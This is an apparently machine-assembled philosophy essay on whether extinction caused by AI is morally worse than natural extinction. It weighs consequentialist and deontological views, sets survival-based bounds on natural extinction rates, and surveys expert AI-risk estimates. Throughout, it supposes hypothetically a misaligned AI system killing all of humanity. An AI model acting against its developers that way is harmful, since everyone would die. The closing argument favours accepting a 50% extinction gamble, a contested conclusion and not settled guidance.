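# Is human-caused extinction morally worse than natural extinction? The consequentialist denial and its consequences for AI

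## What the claim says and the distinctions it denies

Some consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think human extinction would be no worse morally if people caused it than if it resulted from a natural event, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano eruption. This matters for AI because advanced AI might kill everyone but might also protect people from other deadly threats. If deaths count the same whatever their cause, one can compare the risk AI adds with the risk it removes. Many critics of this comparison are deontologists, who hold that an act can be wrong even when it would lead to the best result. They argue that exposing people to a new danger differs morally from leaving an old one in place.

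In one hypothetical case, an asteroid hits Earth and kills everyone. In another, an AI system kills everyone, and the staff of the company that built it knew there was some chance of this. In both cases the same people die, at the same ages and with the same pain and fear, and the same future is lost. The AI system has no moral standing of its own, which matters because some philosophers use "human" broadly enough to include non-biological descendants, and for them an AI that deserved moral concern might mean that humanity had not quite ended. The asteroid case is a *natural extinction*, the end of humanity through a hazard no person created. The AI case is a *human-imposed extinction*, the end of humanity through something people did. The *equal-badness claim* is that a death, or an extinction, is equally bad whether nature or human action causes it, other things being equal.

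Other things would rarely be equal. An asteroid might come after months of warning and dread, while an AI system might kill without notice, and everyone can agree that such differences matter. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, scores ten imagined extinctions on suffering, consent, design (whether anyone meant it to happen), legitimacy and reversibility. The asteroid and the misaligned AI, a system acting outside its developers' rules, match on four of these: suffering is high, nobody consented, nobody planned the outcome and nothing can undo it. They differ only on legitimacy, which Akova marks as absent for the AI and not applicable to the asteroid. Akova thinks such differences can change how bad an extinction is overall, but does not weight them. Someone who accepts the equal-badness claim would say that the difference in legitimacy alone does not change how bad the outcome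 is.

### Worse outcomes, wrong acts and blame

The equal-badness claim concerns only whether one outcome is worse than another. Whether one act is more wrong than another and whether somebody is to blame are two further questions. The claim alone is therefore not an excuse for AI developers, though it is easily mistaken for one.

In the asteroid case as described, nobody acts, so there is no wrongdoing to compare with building the AI. If a government had a rocket that could deflect the asteroid but chose not to launch it, we could ask whether that choice was as wrong as building the AI. Someone could think the company that built the AI acted more wrongly and still think the two outcomes equally bad. Blame may not match either judgement, because a company with good evidence that its system was safe may deserve less blame than a government that refused to launch out of spite.

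*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of how far justification and blame can diverge. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep other citizens out. Yet when the police break in without justification, their act is, if anything, morally worse than a private burglar's. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

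Consequentialists nevertheless judge acts by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that they first settle which states of affairs are good, then count as right whatever choices bring about more of that good. Suppose that building an AI system raises the chance that AI kills everyone by *a* percentage points and lowers the chance that something else does by *b* points. Leaving other effects aside, a consequentialist who accepts the equal-badness claim favours building whenever *b* > *a*. One who thought a human-imposed extinction *w* times as bad as a natural one would require *b* > *wa*. A deontologist may decline to use either inequality to settle the matter.

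The moral dispute is therefore about *w* and about whether to decide this way at all. The size of *b* is an empirical question, and it depends heavily on what the "something else" includes.

### Reasons, welfare and constraints

The consequentialist's rule assumes that reasons for action are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they give everyone the same aim. The fact that fewer people would die, for example, is a reason for the company, the government and a passer-by alike. An *agent-relative* reason refers to the person who has it. My reason not to kill is about my own conduct, and it need not direct me to reduce killing by others. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of phoning a friend because the call would make her happy. Your reason is agent-neutral if you would have just as much reason to phone a stranger whom the call would please equally,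 and agent-relative if it matters that she is your friend.

Consequentialists generally treat the good as agent-neutral, meaning that it gives everyone the same aims. On their view, an engineer at an AI company and an astronomer watching for asteroids share the aim of preventing human extinction. The engineer has no special reason to avoid being the one who causes it.

That still does not establish the equal-badness claim, because everyone might have a reason to prevent killings in particular, in addition to their reason to prevent deaths. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, points out that a consequentialist can say this. In the paper's example, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A consequentialist who regards killings as especially bad will still tell you to kill, since one killing is better than two. Robert Nozick called a closely related position a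 "utilitarianism of rights", on which respect for rights is one of the goods to maximise. A person with such a view could judge the AI extinction worse than the asteroid extinction and still be a consequentialist.

The missing premise is *welfarism*, the view that only how well lives go makes an outcome better or worse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfarism* (2021), facts about well-being fully determine which possible world is better. If lightning kills a woman at fifty in one world and a murderer kills her at fifty in another, and her life and everyone else's go equally well in both, a welfarist ranks the two worlds as equally good. Applying the same reasoning to everyone alive gives the equal-badness claim. Welfarism is slightly stronger than the claim requires. Someone who also valued great paintings for their own sake could accept equal badness, because the paintings would decay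 whether the asteroid or the AI killed everyone.

Opponents can grant that the outcomes are equally bad and still appeal to *constraints*, duties not to do certain things to people even when doing them would bring about a better outcome. For example, a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five others who will die without them. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the word for duties that do not arise from special relationships, so the duty not to kill a stranger is a constraint in this sense but a parent's duty to a child is not. They also note that some deontologists hold that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while others think that constraints can give way, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. This disagreement matters for extinction, because an approaching asteroid that only a dangerous AI system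 could stop would presumably be such a case.

Philosophers usually classify constraints as agent-relative, and critics complain that they amount to keeping one's own hands clean while more people die. Dougherty thinks deontologists can avoid this complaint. The usual constraint requires each person to ensure that *she* does not kill to prevent more killings by others. A constraint could instead require each person to ensure that *nobody* kills for that reason. A bystander would then have the same reason to oppose the killing as the person about to commit it. If a constraint against endangering everyone took this form, the public would have the same reason to stop a reckless AI company as the company would have to stop itself. So the objection to imposing AI risk does not depend on agent-relative reasons, although many of its defenders state it in those terms.

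### Doing, allowing and risking

The distinction between *doing and allowing* separates causing a harm from failing to prevent it. In James Rachels's standard examples, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. Quinn disagreed. He thought it takes much stronger reasons to justify killing someone than letting someone die, even though an unjustified killing may be no worse than an unjustified letting-die.

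Quinn's position shows how a person could accept everything the equal-badness claim says about outcomes and still reject the rule that consequentialists draw from it. The company that builds the AI would need a stronger justification than the government that leaves its rocket on the pad, with the same number of lives at stake. (An asteroid that nobody could have deflected falls outside the distinction altogether, since people allow only what they could have prevented.)

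AI developers would normally be accepting some chance of killing people, not choosing to kill them. This is *risk imposition*, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still imposed a risk on the people he passed. Uncertainty also doesn't turn doing into allowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that they will fail. If the victim dies of the poison, the poisoner has killed him, even though the doses might have failed.

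### Dying out and there being no people

The asteroid and the AI take away the same future, but philosophers disagree about how much a lost future counts. Émile Torres, a philosopher, separates the process of dying out from the state of having no people afterwards. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. On *further-loss views*, extinction is worse than that because it also prevents future people from living and future happiness, science and art from existing.

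A catastrophe that kills ten billion people would leave a billion survivors in a world of eleven billion, but would end humanity in a world of ten billion. An equivalence theorist thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad. A further-loss theorist thinks the extinction is worse, perhaps vastly worse. Derek Parfit, for example, thought the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. The two sides also disagree about extinction in which nobody dies early. If everyone freely decided to have no children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the result, whereas the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought such a universal refusal would be the greatest crime imaginable. A third group, pro-extinctionists, think a world without people would be better than one with them, though almost none of them favour getting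 there by killing.

The word "equivalence" can mislead here, because equivalence views don't concern whether nature or human action causes the extinction. The equal-badness claim is compatible with both equivalence views and further-loss views. An equivalence view counts the deaths of everyone alive in both cases, and a further-loss view adds the same enormous loss to each.

The dispute matters more when the comparison is between extinction and ordinary deaths. In this debate, a *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On that view, the interests of a child who would be born in 2200 only if humanity survives give us no reason to prevent extinction. An *impersonal view* also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives, including that child. Someone with a person-affecting view can weigh a chance of extinction directly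 against the years of life that AI-assisted medicine might add for people now living. Someone with an impersonal view who expects the future to be long and good will usually find those years small by comparison.

### Three baselines for AI risk

Anyone who weighs AI risk against the risks people face without it has to say which risks those are. There are three candidates:

- *Natural extinction risk* is the chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other hazard no person created ends humanity.
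- *All non-AI extinction risk* adds the human-made dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.
- *Background mortality* is the rate at which people now alive die of ageing, disease and accident. It measures individual deaths, which continue whether or not humanity survives.

*Background extinction risk* is the chance per year or century that humanity ends if advanced AI is not built. The phrase can cover only natural hazards or every hazard other than AI, so a writer who uses it needs to say which. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For an eighty-year-old, the yearly hazard rate of death is the chance of dying before turning eighty-one. The total chance that AI ever kills everyone is not a hazard rate, and comparing it with a yearly rate without conversion will mislead readers.

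The three baselines differ by orders of magnitude. Natural extinction risk is the smallest, and background mortality is the largest, since it will kill nearly everyone now alive within about a century. The same estimate of AI risk can therefore seem reckless compared with one baseline and modest compared with another, even if no one's moral view has changed. Only the part of a baseline that AI would remove counts in AI's favour and belongs in *b*.

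The choice of baseline also affects how much the comparison depends on the equal-badness claim. If the baseline includes only natural hazards, the comparison is between human-imposed and natural extinction, which is what the claim is about. If it also includes nuclear war, there are human-imposed extinctions on both sides of the comparison, and someone who rejects the claim can still compare those with one another.

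In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker describes extinction as a "shuffling up of deaths" that were coming anyway, and concludes that people should develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) even at a substantial risk of extinction. That conclusion does not follow just from the claim that deaths from AI and from background mortality are equally bad. Ageing kills individuals and leaves their children alive, so the conclusion also depends on the lost future counting for little. Decker argues for that premise separately, giving weight to the preferences of people alive now and none to the absence of future people. His ethics starts from self-interest, so he is not arguing as an agent-neutral consequentialist. A consequentialist who did count future people could agree that a death from AI is no worse than a death from old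 age, and still deny that any number of deaths from old age adds up to an extinction.

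## The argument that a death is equally bad whatever causes it

Consequentialists who want to weigh AI risk directly against other risks can defend the comparison in five steps:

1. Death is bad for the person who dies because of the good life it takes away.
2. The cause of a death does not change how much good life it takes away.
3. One outcome is worse than another only if it contains greater losses of this kind.
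4. Everyone should choose whatever has the best expected outcome.
5. So people may accept a chance of death from one cause in exchange for removing an equal chance of an equal loss from another cause.

Steps 1 to 3 lead to the claim that a death is equally bad whatever causes it. Step 4 turns that claim into a rule for choosing, and step 5 applies the rule to risks.

### What each step assumes

Philosophers call the idea in step 1 the *deprivation account*. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, apparently because we are not around to experience it. Handfield replies in *A good exit* that death deprives us of benefits whether or not we are there to notice. Burri defends the account in a doctoral thesis on permissible harm and adds that the badness of death helps explain why killing is wrong. If the victim's loss were the whole explanation, a killing would be no worse than a natural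 death that caused the same loss.

The deprivation account does not make all deaths equally bad. A woman who dies at thirty usually loses more than one who dies at ninety. Her loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an AI system kills her the day before an asteroid would have, the AI has deprived her of one day. We can therefore rely on Step 2 only when we compare people who would have gone on to live equally good lives.

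Handfield makes a similar point about the species. The stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction now is extinction later, and the loss is whatever would have happened in between. Someone who counts only people now alive will care a great deal whether everyone dies in 2030 or in 2200, because by 2200 those people would be dead anyway. For that person, reducing the risk of extinction in 2030 by one percentage point is worth more than reducing the risk of extinction in 2200 by the same amount.

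Future people need separate treatment because those who never exist are not deprived of anything. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, treats their absence as an impersonal loss, meaning that history contains less well-being although nobody is worse off. Someone who accepts impersonal losses can add this one to step 3, and it is the same whether the extinction is human-caused or natural.

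Step 3 needs welfarism, because without it an injustice could make an outcome worse even if nobody's life went worse. Step 4 needs agent-neutrality, because it requires everyone to act on the same ranking. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a father could rank outcomes by well-being alone and still count his daughter's well-being for more than a stranger's, and an engineer could give extra weight to deaths that she would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists agent-neutrality among the eleven claims that make up classic utilitarianism, and notes that most pairs of these claims are logically independent.

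The one-for-one trade in step 5 depends less on attitudes to risk than it might seem to. Suppose that building an AI system adds two percentage points of extinction risk and removes two points of risk from another, equally large loss. The total chance of extinction stays the same, so even a very cautious person has no reason to prefer either option on the odds alone. Attitudes to risk matter more when the losses are unequal. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A cautious person might think that gamble much worse than 80 million certain deaths, even if they don't think the cause of a death matters.

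### The two drownings

Someone who accepts that the outcomes are equally bad may still doubt step 4, because it ignores whether an agent kills people or lets them die. James Rachels's two drowning cases are the best-known attempt to remove that doubt. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked the American Medical Association's policy that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. He wanted two cases that differed only in whether the agent kills or lets die, so he gave Smith and Jones the same plan and the same motive. Each stands to inherit a large sum if his cousin dies, and Jones is even ready to push the boy's head back under the water.

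Rachels imagined Jones pleading that he had only stood there. If letting die were less bad in itself, the plea should carry some weight, but Rachels thought it carried none. He suggested that people think killing is worse in itself because the killings they hear about are mostly murders, while the cases of letting die mostly involve humane doctors. On his account, they are reacting to the motives and mistake this for a reaction to killing. Experiments can test this psychological conjecture.

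Rachels also answered the objection that a doctor who gives a lethal injection causes the death, whereas when a doctor stops treatment, the cancer causes it. He wrote that causing a death is bad because death is a great evil. If we have already decided that a death is no worse for the patient than living on, the usual reason not to cause it no longer applies. This fits the consequentialist argument because it makes the reason not to kill depend on how bad the death is.

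The drownings support step 4 much more than steps 1 to 3, because nobody doubted that the boy loses the same life in both cases. Jones is also a poor stand-in for nature, since he could easily have saved the child. He is more like a government that doesn't launch its rocket because it wants the asteroid to hit. Many people who think AI developers need a special justification would condemn that government just as strongly.

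In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) raised a different doubt about giving much weight to how an agent causes a death. Suppose you can either kill one person to save two or let the two die. McMahan found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in a human life. But his doubt applies only when refusing to kill means an extra person dies. If an AI system adds exactly as much extinction risk as it removes, the expected number of deaths is the same with or without it, so even a slight reason against killing would be enough to reject it. Someone could agree with McMahan and still require the system to remove more risk than it adds, though by his reasoning it would not need to remove twice as much.

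### Kagan's objection

Rachels changes one factor, holds everything else fixed and sees whether our moral judgement changes. The philosopher Shelly Kagan calls this a contrast argument. In *The additive fallacy* (1988), he objected that a factor may matter in one pair of cases even if it makes no difference in another. The drownings would settle every case only if each factor always added the same amount to the total, whatever else was present.

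Many things do not add up in this way. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the examples of mediocre footballers who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant players who do not work together, and of tasty ingredients that combine into a disgusting dish.

An invented scoring scheme shows how the drownings could hide a moral difference between killing and letting die. Give a murderous motive ten points of wrongness and an innocent motive none, and give killing six points and letting die two. If we add the points, Smith scores sixteen and Jones twelve, so anyone who finds the two men equally bad has to reject the scheme. But if only the larger number counts, both men score ten because of their motive. With innocent motives, Smith would score six and Jones two.

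Rachels also thought that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons. But the patients in his example have lives that have become a burden to them. AI developers do not want anyone to die, and the people they endanger want to live. Neither of Rachels's pairs has that combination, so we can learn little from them about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it in the AI case.

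The same objection weakens a common argument on the other side. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to supply organs for five, but this does not show that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters as much, or at all, when everyone on Earth may die.

A welfarist can avoid the problem by deriving equal badness from the principle that only well-being counts, rather than from pairs of cases. But the welfarist must then defend that principle, and people who think that murder in itself makes the world worse will not accept it.

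### Consequentialists who count killings

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered consequentialists a way to reject that principle. Like the "utilitarianism of rights", the goal-rights view he set out in *Rights and Agency* (1982) holds that a violation of someone's rights makes an outcome worse in itself. Someone with this view can accept step 4 and still deny the equal-badness claim.

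According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists use a similar argument to explain why the surgeon must not operate. If one killing is worse than five deaths that are not killings, operating makes the world worse. But if the five patients are dying because someone tried to murder them, counting killings favours killing one person, as in the mafia example. Most people still think the surgeon would be wrong to operate.

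For AI, the effect of giving killings extra weight therefore depends on what the baseline includes. Using a dangerous AI system to stop an asteroid is like the original transplant case, because only the deaths caused by the AI would be killings. Using it to prevent a nuclear war is like the case of the attempted murders, because the deaths in the war would also be killings, so the extra weight cancels out.

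One can weigh rights against well-being, so that a killing is, say, five times as bad as a natural death. If we ignore future people, each percentage point of extinction risk from AI would then have to remove more than five points of natural extinction risk to be justified. Or one can give rights absolute priority, so that no other kind of loss can outweigh a violation. That would forbid building an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone even if an asteroid would certainly kill everyone without it, which is very hard to believe.

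Future people matter here because those who never exist have no rights to violate. Let *L* be the badness of the deaths of everyone alive in a natural extinction, *F* the badness of losing all future lives, and *k* the number of times worse a killing is than a natural death. A human-imposed extinction is then *w* times as bad as a natural one, where

*w* = (*kL* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*).

If future lives have no moral weight, *w* equals *k*. But if *k* is five and the lost future is 99 times as bad as the deaths, *w* is only 1.04. The goal-rights view therefore makes a large difference to someone with a person-affecting view and almost none to someone who expects a vast and happy future. Its defenders must also decide whether an accident violates the right not to be killed. If only deliberate killing does, extinction caused by an AI system against its makers' wishes might get no extra weight.

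### Whether the ranking can differ from person to person

Sen also considered letting different people rank the same outcomes differently. The surgeon could then regard a world in which she kills someone as worse than an onlooker would, and neither would be mistaken. He compared this to Mount Everest, which might be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east. An AI company could similarly say that an extinction it caused would be worse from its own position.

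Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, thought that the analogy with the two viewers of Everest fails. Their judgements differ because different patterns of light reach them, but nothing similar explains how a boy's broken leg could be terrible from his father's position and less terrible from a neighbour's. Regan also asked why each person should act on the ranking from his own position, even if outcomes could be good from one position and bad from another. He admitted that this argument was weaker than his arguments against cruder readings of Sen, and a defender of agent-relative reasons may feel that the question needs no answer.

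Regan's practical objection is harder to dismiss. If two fathers each favour their own child, each may fail to help the other's child when he could have helped that child more, and both children end up worse off. Two AI companies could make the same mistake. Suppose each can remove one percentage point of extinction risk from its own system or two from its rival's, and they cannot make a deal. If each regards an extinction it causes as three times as bad as one its rival causes, each will work on its own system, and the total risk will fall by about two points. If each had worked on the other's system, the total would have fallen by about four, and each company would have been less likely to cause an extinction itself.

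Personal rankings also permit some versions of the transplant that its opponents want to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which the surgeon herself wounded the five patients. If she doesn't operate, she will have killed five people instead of one, so operating is better even on her own ranking. A company whose first AI system already endangered everyone could use the same reasoning to justify releasing a second dangerous system to contain it. Anyone who objects to that has to appeal to a duty not to harm people, not just to a different ranking of outcomes.

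### Whether humanity destroying itself is a separate evil

Giving extra weight to each killing makes little difference to how bad extinction is if the lost future is vast. Someone might still think that humanity's destruction of itself is an evil in addition to the wrongs done to the people who die. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, draws three reasons for this view from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He focuses on extinctions that humans directly cause and in which no other intelligence replaces us.

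The first argument is from natural law. Aquinas thought that God's plan for us shows in our natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we drove ourselves extinct, we would collectively fail in that duty, completely and permanently. The second argument is from humility. Pride, in Aquinas's sense, means acting as if we had God's powers, and decisions about life and death belong to God. If a technology we could not control killed everyone, we would have overrated our mastery of it and made such a decision for all of humanity. The third argument is that human beings, made in God's image, are the most valuable part of the physical creation, so without us the universe would lack a whole kind of goodness.

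These reasons depend on the cause of extinction to different degrees. An asteroid would destroy the most valuable part of creation as thoroughly as an AI system would. It would also stop humanity from fulfilling its purpose, although nobody would be at fault if nobody could have deflected it. The charge of pride depends most on human action, but it can also apply to natural extinction. Riedener thinks it would presumably be proud to assume that no asteroid could wipe us out. He says only that allowing a natural extinction "might not be as grave" as causing our own, and he would still call it a large-scale moral failure.

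Most of this is criticism of how humanity would have behaved, and someone could accept it while thinking the two outcomes equally bad. To argue that the outcome itself is worse, one would have to hold that a history ending in pride is worse even if everyone's life goes just as well in it. Riedener offers a basis for that view. He describes the core of the arguments from natural law and humility as a kind of *perfectionism*, which here means that we ought to fulfil our role in the scheme of things and accept its limits. He thinks people can hold this view without believing in God. A perfectionist of this sort could reject step 3.

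Welfarists answer that the effects on people fully explain how bad an extinction is. For Da Silva, extinction is bad because it harms people already alive and prevents the well-being that future people would have had. How it comes about matters only because some ways involve more suffering or cut short better lives. On this view, pride is dangerous because proud people take careless risks, which makes extinction more likely but no worse if it happens.

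Pride is also an odd explanation for why an extinction is bad. Suppose two companies take the same reckless gamble, one on each of two identical Earths, and one kills everyone while the other gets lucky. Both were equally proud, so pride does not explain why the first outcome is worse. Riedener could reply that actually deciding the fate of the species is the graver form of pride. But he compares continuing with risky technologies as we do now to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting, and that driver does wrong even if he hits nobody. The comparison supports a duty to take care much better than it supports the claim that one extinction is worse than another.

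### Differences that a strict welfarist accepts

A welfarist can still care a great deal whether a danger is natural or human-made, because the cause often changes other things that affect people's lives.

Fear and distrust are the most immediate effects. If patients knew that surgeons might take their organs, some would stop going to hospital, including many whose organs no surgeon would have taken. Similarly, people who believe that a company is risking their lives may live in dread and lose trust in the governments that permit it. These harms occur even if the AI system turns out to be safe. People may dread asteroids too, but an asteroid gives them no reason to distrust anyone, because nobody sent it.

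Let *D* be the badness of extinction and *c* the extra harm from fear and distrust. As before, *a* is the extinction risk that the AI system adds and *b* is the risk it removes. Building the system is worthwhile only if (*b* − *a*)*D* > *c*, so if *c* is above zero, a system that removes only as much risk as it adds is not worth building. If *D* includes the loss of an enormous future, *b* needs to exceed *a* by only a tiny amount to outweigh the fear and distrust, but someone who counts only people now alive may need a larger difference.

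Handfield, following the philosophers James Lenman and Samuel Scheffler, argues that the last generation loses something important because many of its projects need successors to carry them on. This harm seems to belong here, since that generation's research and institutions end prematurely whether an AI system or an asteroid causes the extinction.

A company that endangers everyone and gets away with it also sets a precedent. Some consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, and they worry that surgeons allowed to operate on unwilling donors would often misjudge when it was for the best. AI companies could make similar mistakes, because they would be estimating *a* and *b* for their own products with a great deal of money at stake. Other consequentialists reply that other people's mistakes cannot make a correct decision wrong.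 But even they should count the imitators a decision encourages. This harm arises only if humanity survives the first gamble, because otherwise nobody would be left to imitate the company.

The two extinctions may also differ in who or what survives. The comparison so far has assumed that the AI system has no moral standing. If AI systems went on to have good lives after killing us, a welfarist would have to count those lives, and might conclude that extinction by AI was less bad than extinction by asteroid. If their lives were miserable, it might be far worse. Riedener leaves open whether humanity would fail in its purpose or fulfil it by giving way to a non-human intelligence. Most welfarists also count other animals, which might fare better or worse under an AI system than after an asteroid impact.

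Finally, some risks are easier to remove than others. Deflecting an asteroid takes a working rocket and enough warning, whereas people can avoid a new risk from AI by not building the system, or reduce the risk by building it more carefully. Riedener thinks that safety measures would sacrifice little of the benefit that dangerous technologies promise. If he is right, a consequentialist should compare building an AI system now with building it later and more safely, as well as with never building it. Suppose that building now would add four percentage points of extinction risk and remove five, a net reduction of one. If people waited for better safety methods, the system might add only one point and remove four and a half, because some of the other dangers would have gone unchecked in the meantime. That is a net reduction of three and a half points, so a consequentialist who thinks every extinction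 equally bad should prefer to wait.

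## Comparing AI risk with the rate of natural extinction

How long a consequentialist should wait for safer AI depends partly on how likely humanity is to die out in the meantime. Natural hazards alone are very unlikely to cause extinction in that time. The evidence for this is better than one might expect, given that humans have never gone extinct.

### How humanity's survival limits the natural rate

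Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assessed the risk of natural extinction from how long humanity has lasted, rather than by adding up the probabilities of known natural hazards, which might omit something important. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. A species that faced a high risk of extinction every year would probably not have lasted that long.

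The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate *m*, which makes the chance of surviving for *t* years exp(−*mt*). If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The limit is tighter if we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, which puts the rate probably below 1 in 870,000. The true rate could be much lower than any of these limits.

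Our long survival might just be luck, because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can work out how long it has survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step that must happen before humans can make scientific observations. In their simplest model, the step happens at random at a constant rate. Making it extremely rare raised the near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

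The effect is small because lucky survivors in a very dangerous world would have had to develop science quickly. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years and needed a million years to develop science. The few that developed it before dying out would have taken about 1,000 years on average, whereas our species took much longer.

The bias could be severe if species can't develop science early. If science always took exactly 195,000 years, every species able to study its own extinction risk would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Models in which science requires many steps, or in which the chance of developing it rises steeply over time, can come close to this. But for our survival record to be unsurprising at the 1-in-14,000 limit, the chance of developing science within the first 10,000 years had to be below one in a trillion in these models,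 which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered unrealistic. They also pointed out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Although art is not science, such a large gap makes a fixed timetable for science hard to believe.

Evidence from other species lets us check the limits without relying on our own luck in surviving. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and biologists' estimates of mammal extinction rates all fall within the limits. The rates of most known hazards do too. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, which is close to the highest limit, but few would threaten the whole species. The largest eruption of the past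 two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year was, by his estimate, more than four times the highest natural limit. Some dangers are partly natural and partly human-made, such as a small asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack.

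### Estimates of AI risk

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford and one of the three researchers behind the natural limits, published his own estimates for the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the risk from natural hazards at 1 in 10,000, from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, and from all causes together at 1 in 6. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he explained that natural risk could not really be 1% a century, because humanity would then have been very unlikely to survive the 2,000 centuries it has already lasted. (The chance would have been about one in 500 million.)

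Ord's estimate of natural risk is about one in a million a year, or 0.01% a century. Without AI, his estimate of total risk is about 7% a century, almost all of it human-made. That is roughly 700 times his estimate of natural risk.

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* is therefore too narrow when it describes his 1 in 6 figure as the chance of humanity being "extinguished". Ord also warned that he meant the numbers to show only the right order of magnitude, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

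Newer estimates of AI risk vary widely. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks people who publish at leading AI conferences to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. Only about 10% of the researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

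Some prominent people give shorter time frames or higher odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

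Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves are more useful here, because that speed is part of what people are choosing. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But a catastrophe in that survey means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and most such disasters would leave billions of survivors. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, to end humanity.

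These numbers therefore cannot all go into the same comparison. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, so someone who counts only deaths should not use the whole 10% from the AI Impacts survey. Someone with an impersonal view might think disempowerment is nearly as bad for humanity as extinction, and can use the full 10% as long as the non-AI risks are defined just as broadly.

Even a sceptical estimate of AI risk, 1% this century, is 100 times Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk. It also exceeds the near-certain upper limit on natural risk from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, about 0.7% a century. Hinton's figure is equivalent to about 1% a year, or 10,000 times Ord's natural rate.

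### Launching now, later or never

The AI risk may still be worth taking, because natural hazards never go away, whereas much of the danger from AI might come from a single transition. At a risk of one in a million per year, natural hazards have about a 63% chance of ending humanity within a million years. Suppose a successful AI system would protect humanity for a billion years. Never building it would give us about a million years on average, while building it now with a 50% risk of extinction would give an expected 500 million. If the only options were now and never, someone who cared about the whole future should accept that gamble.

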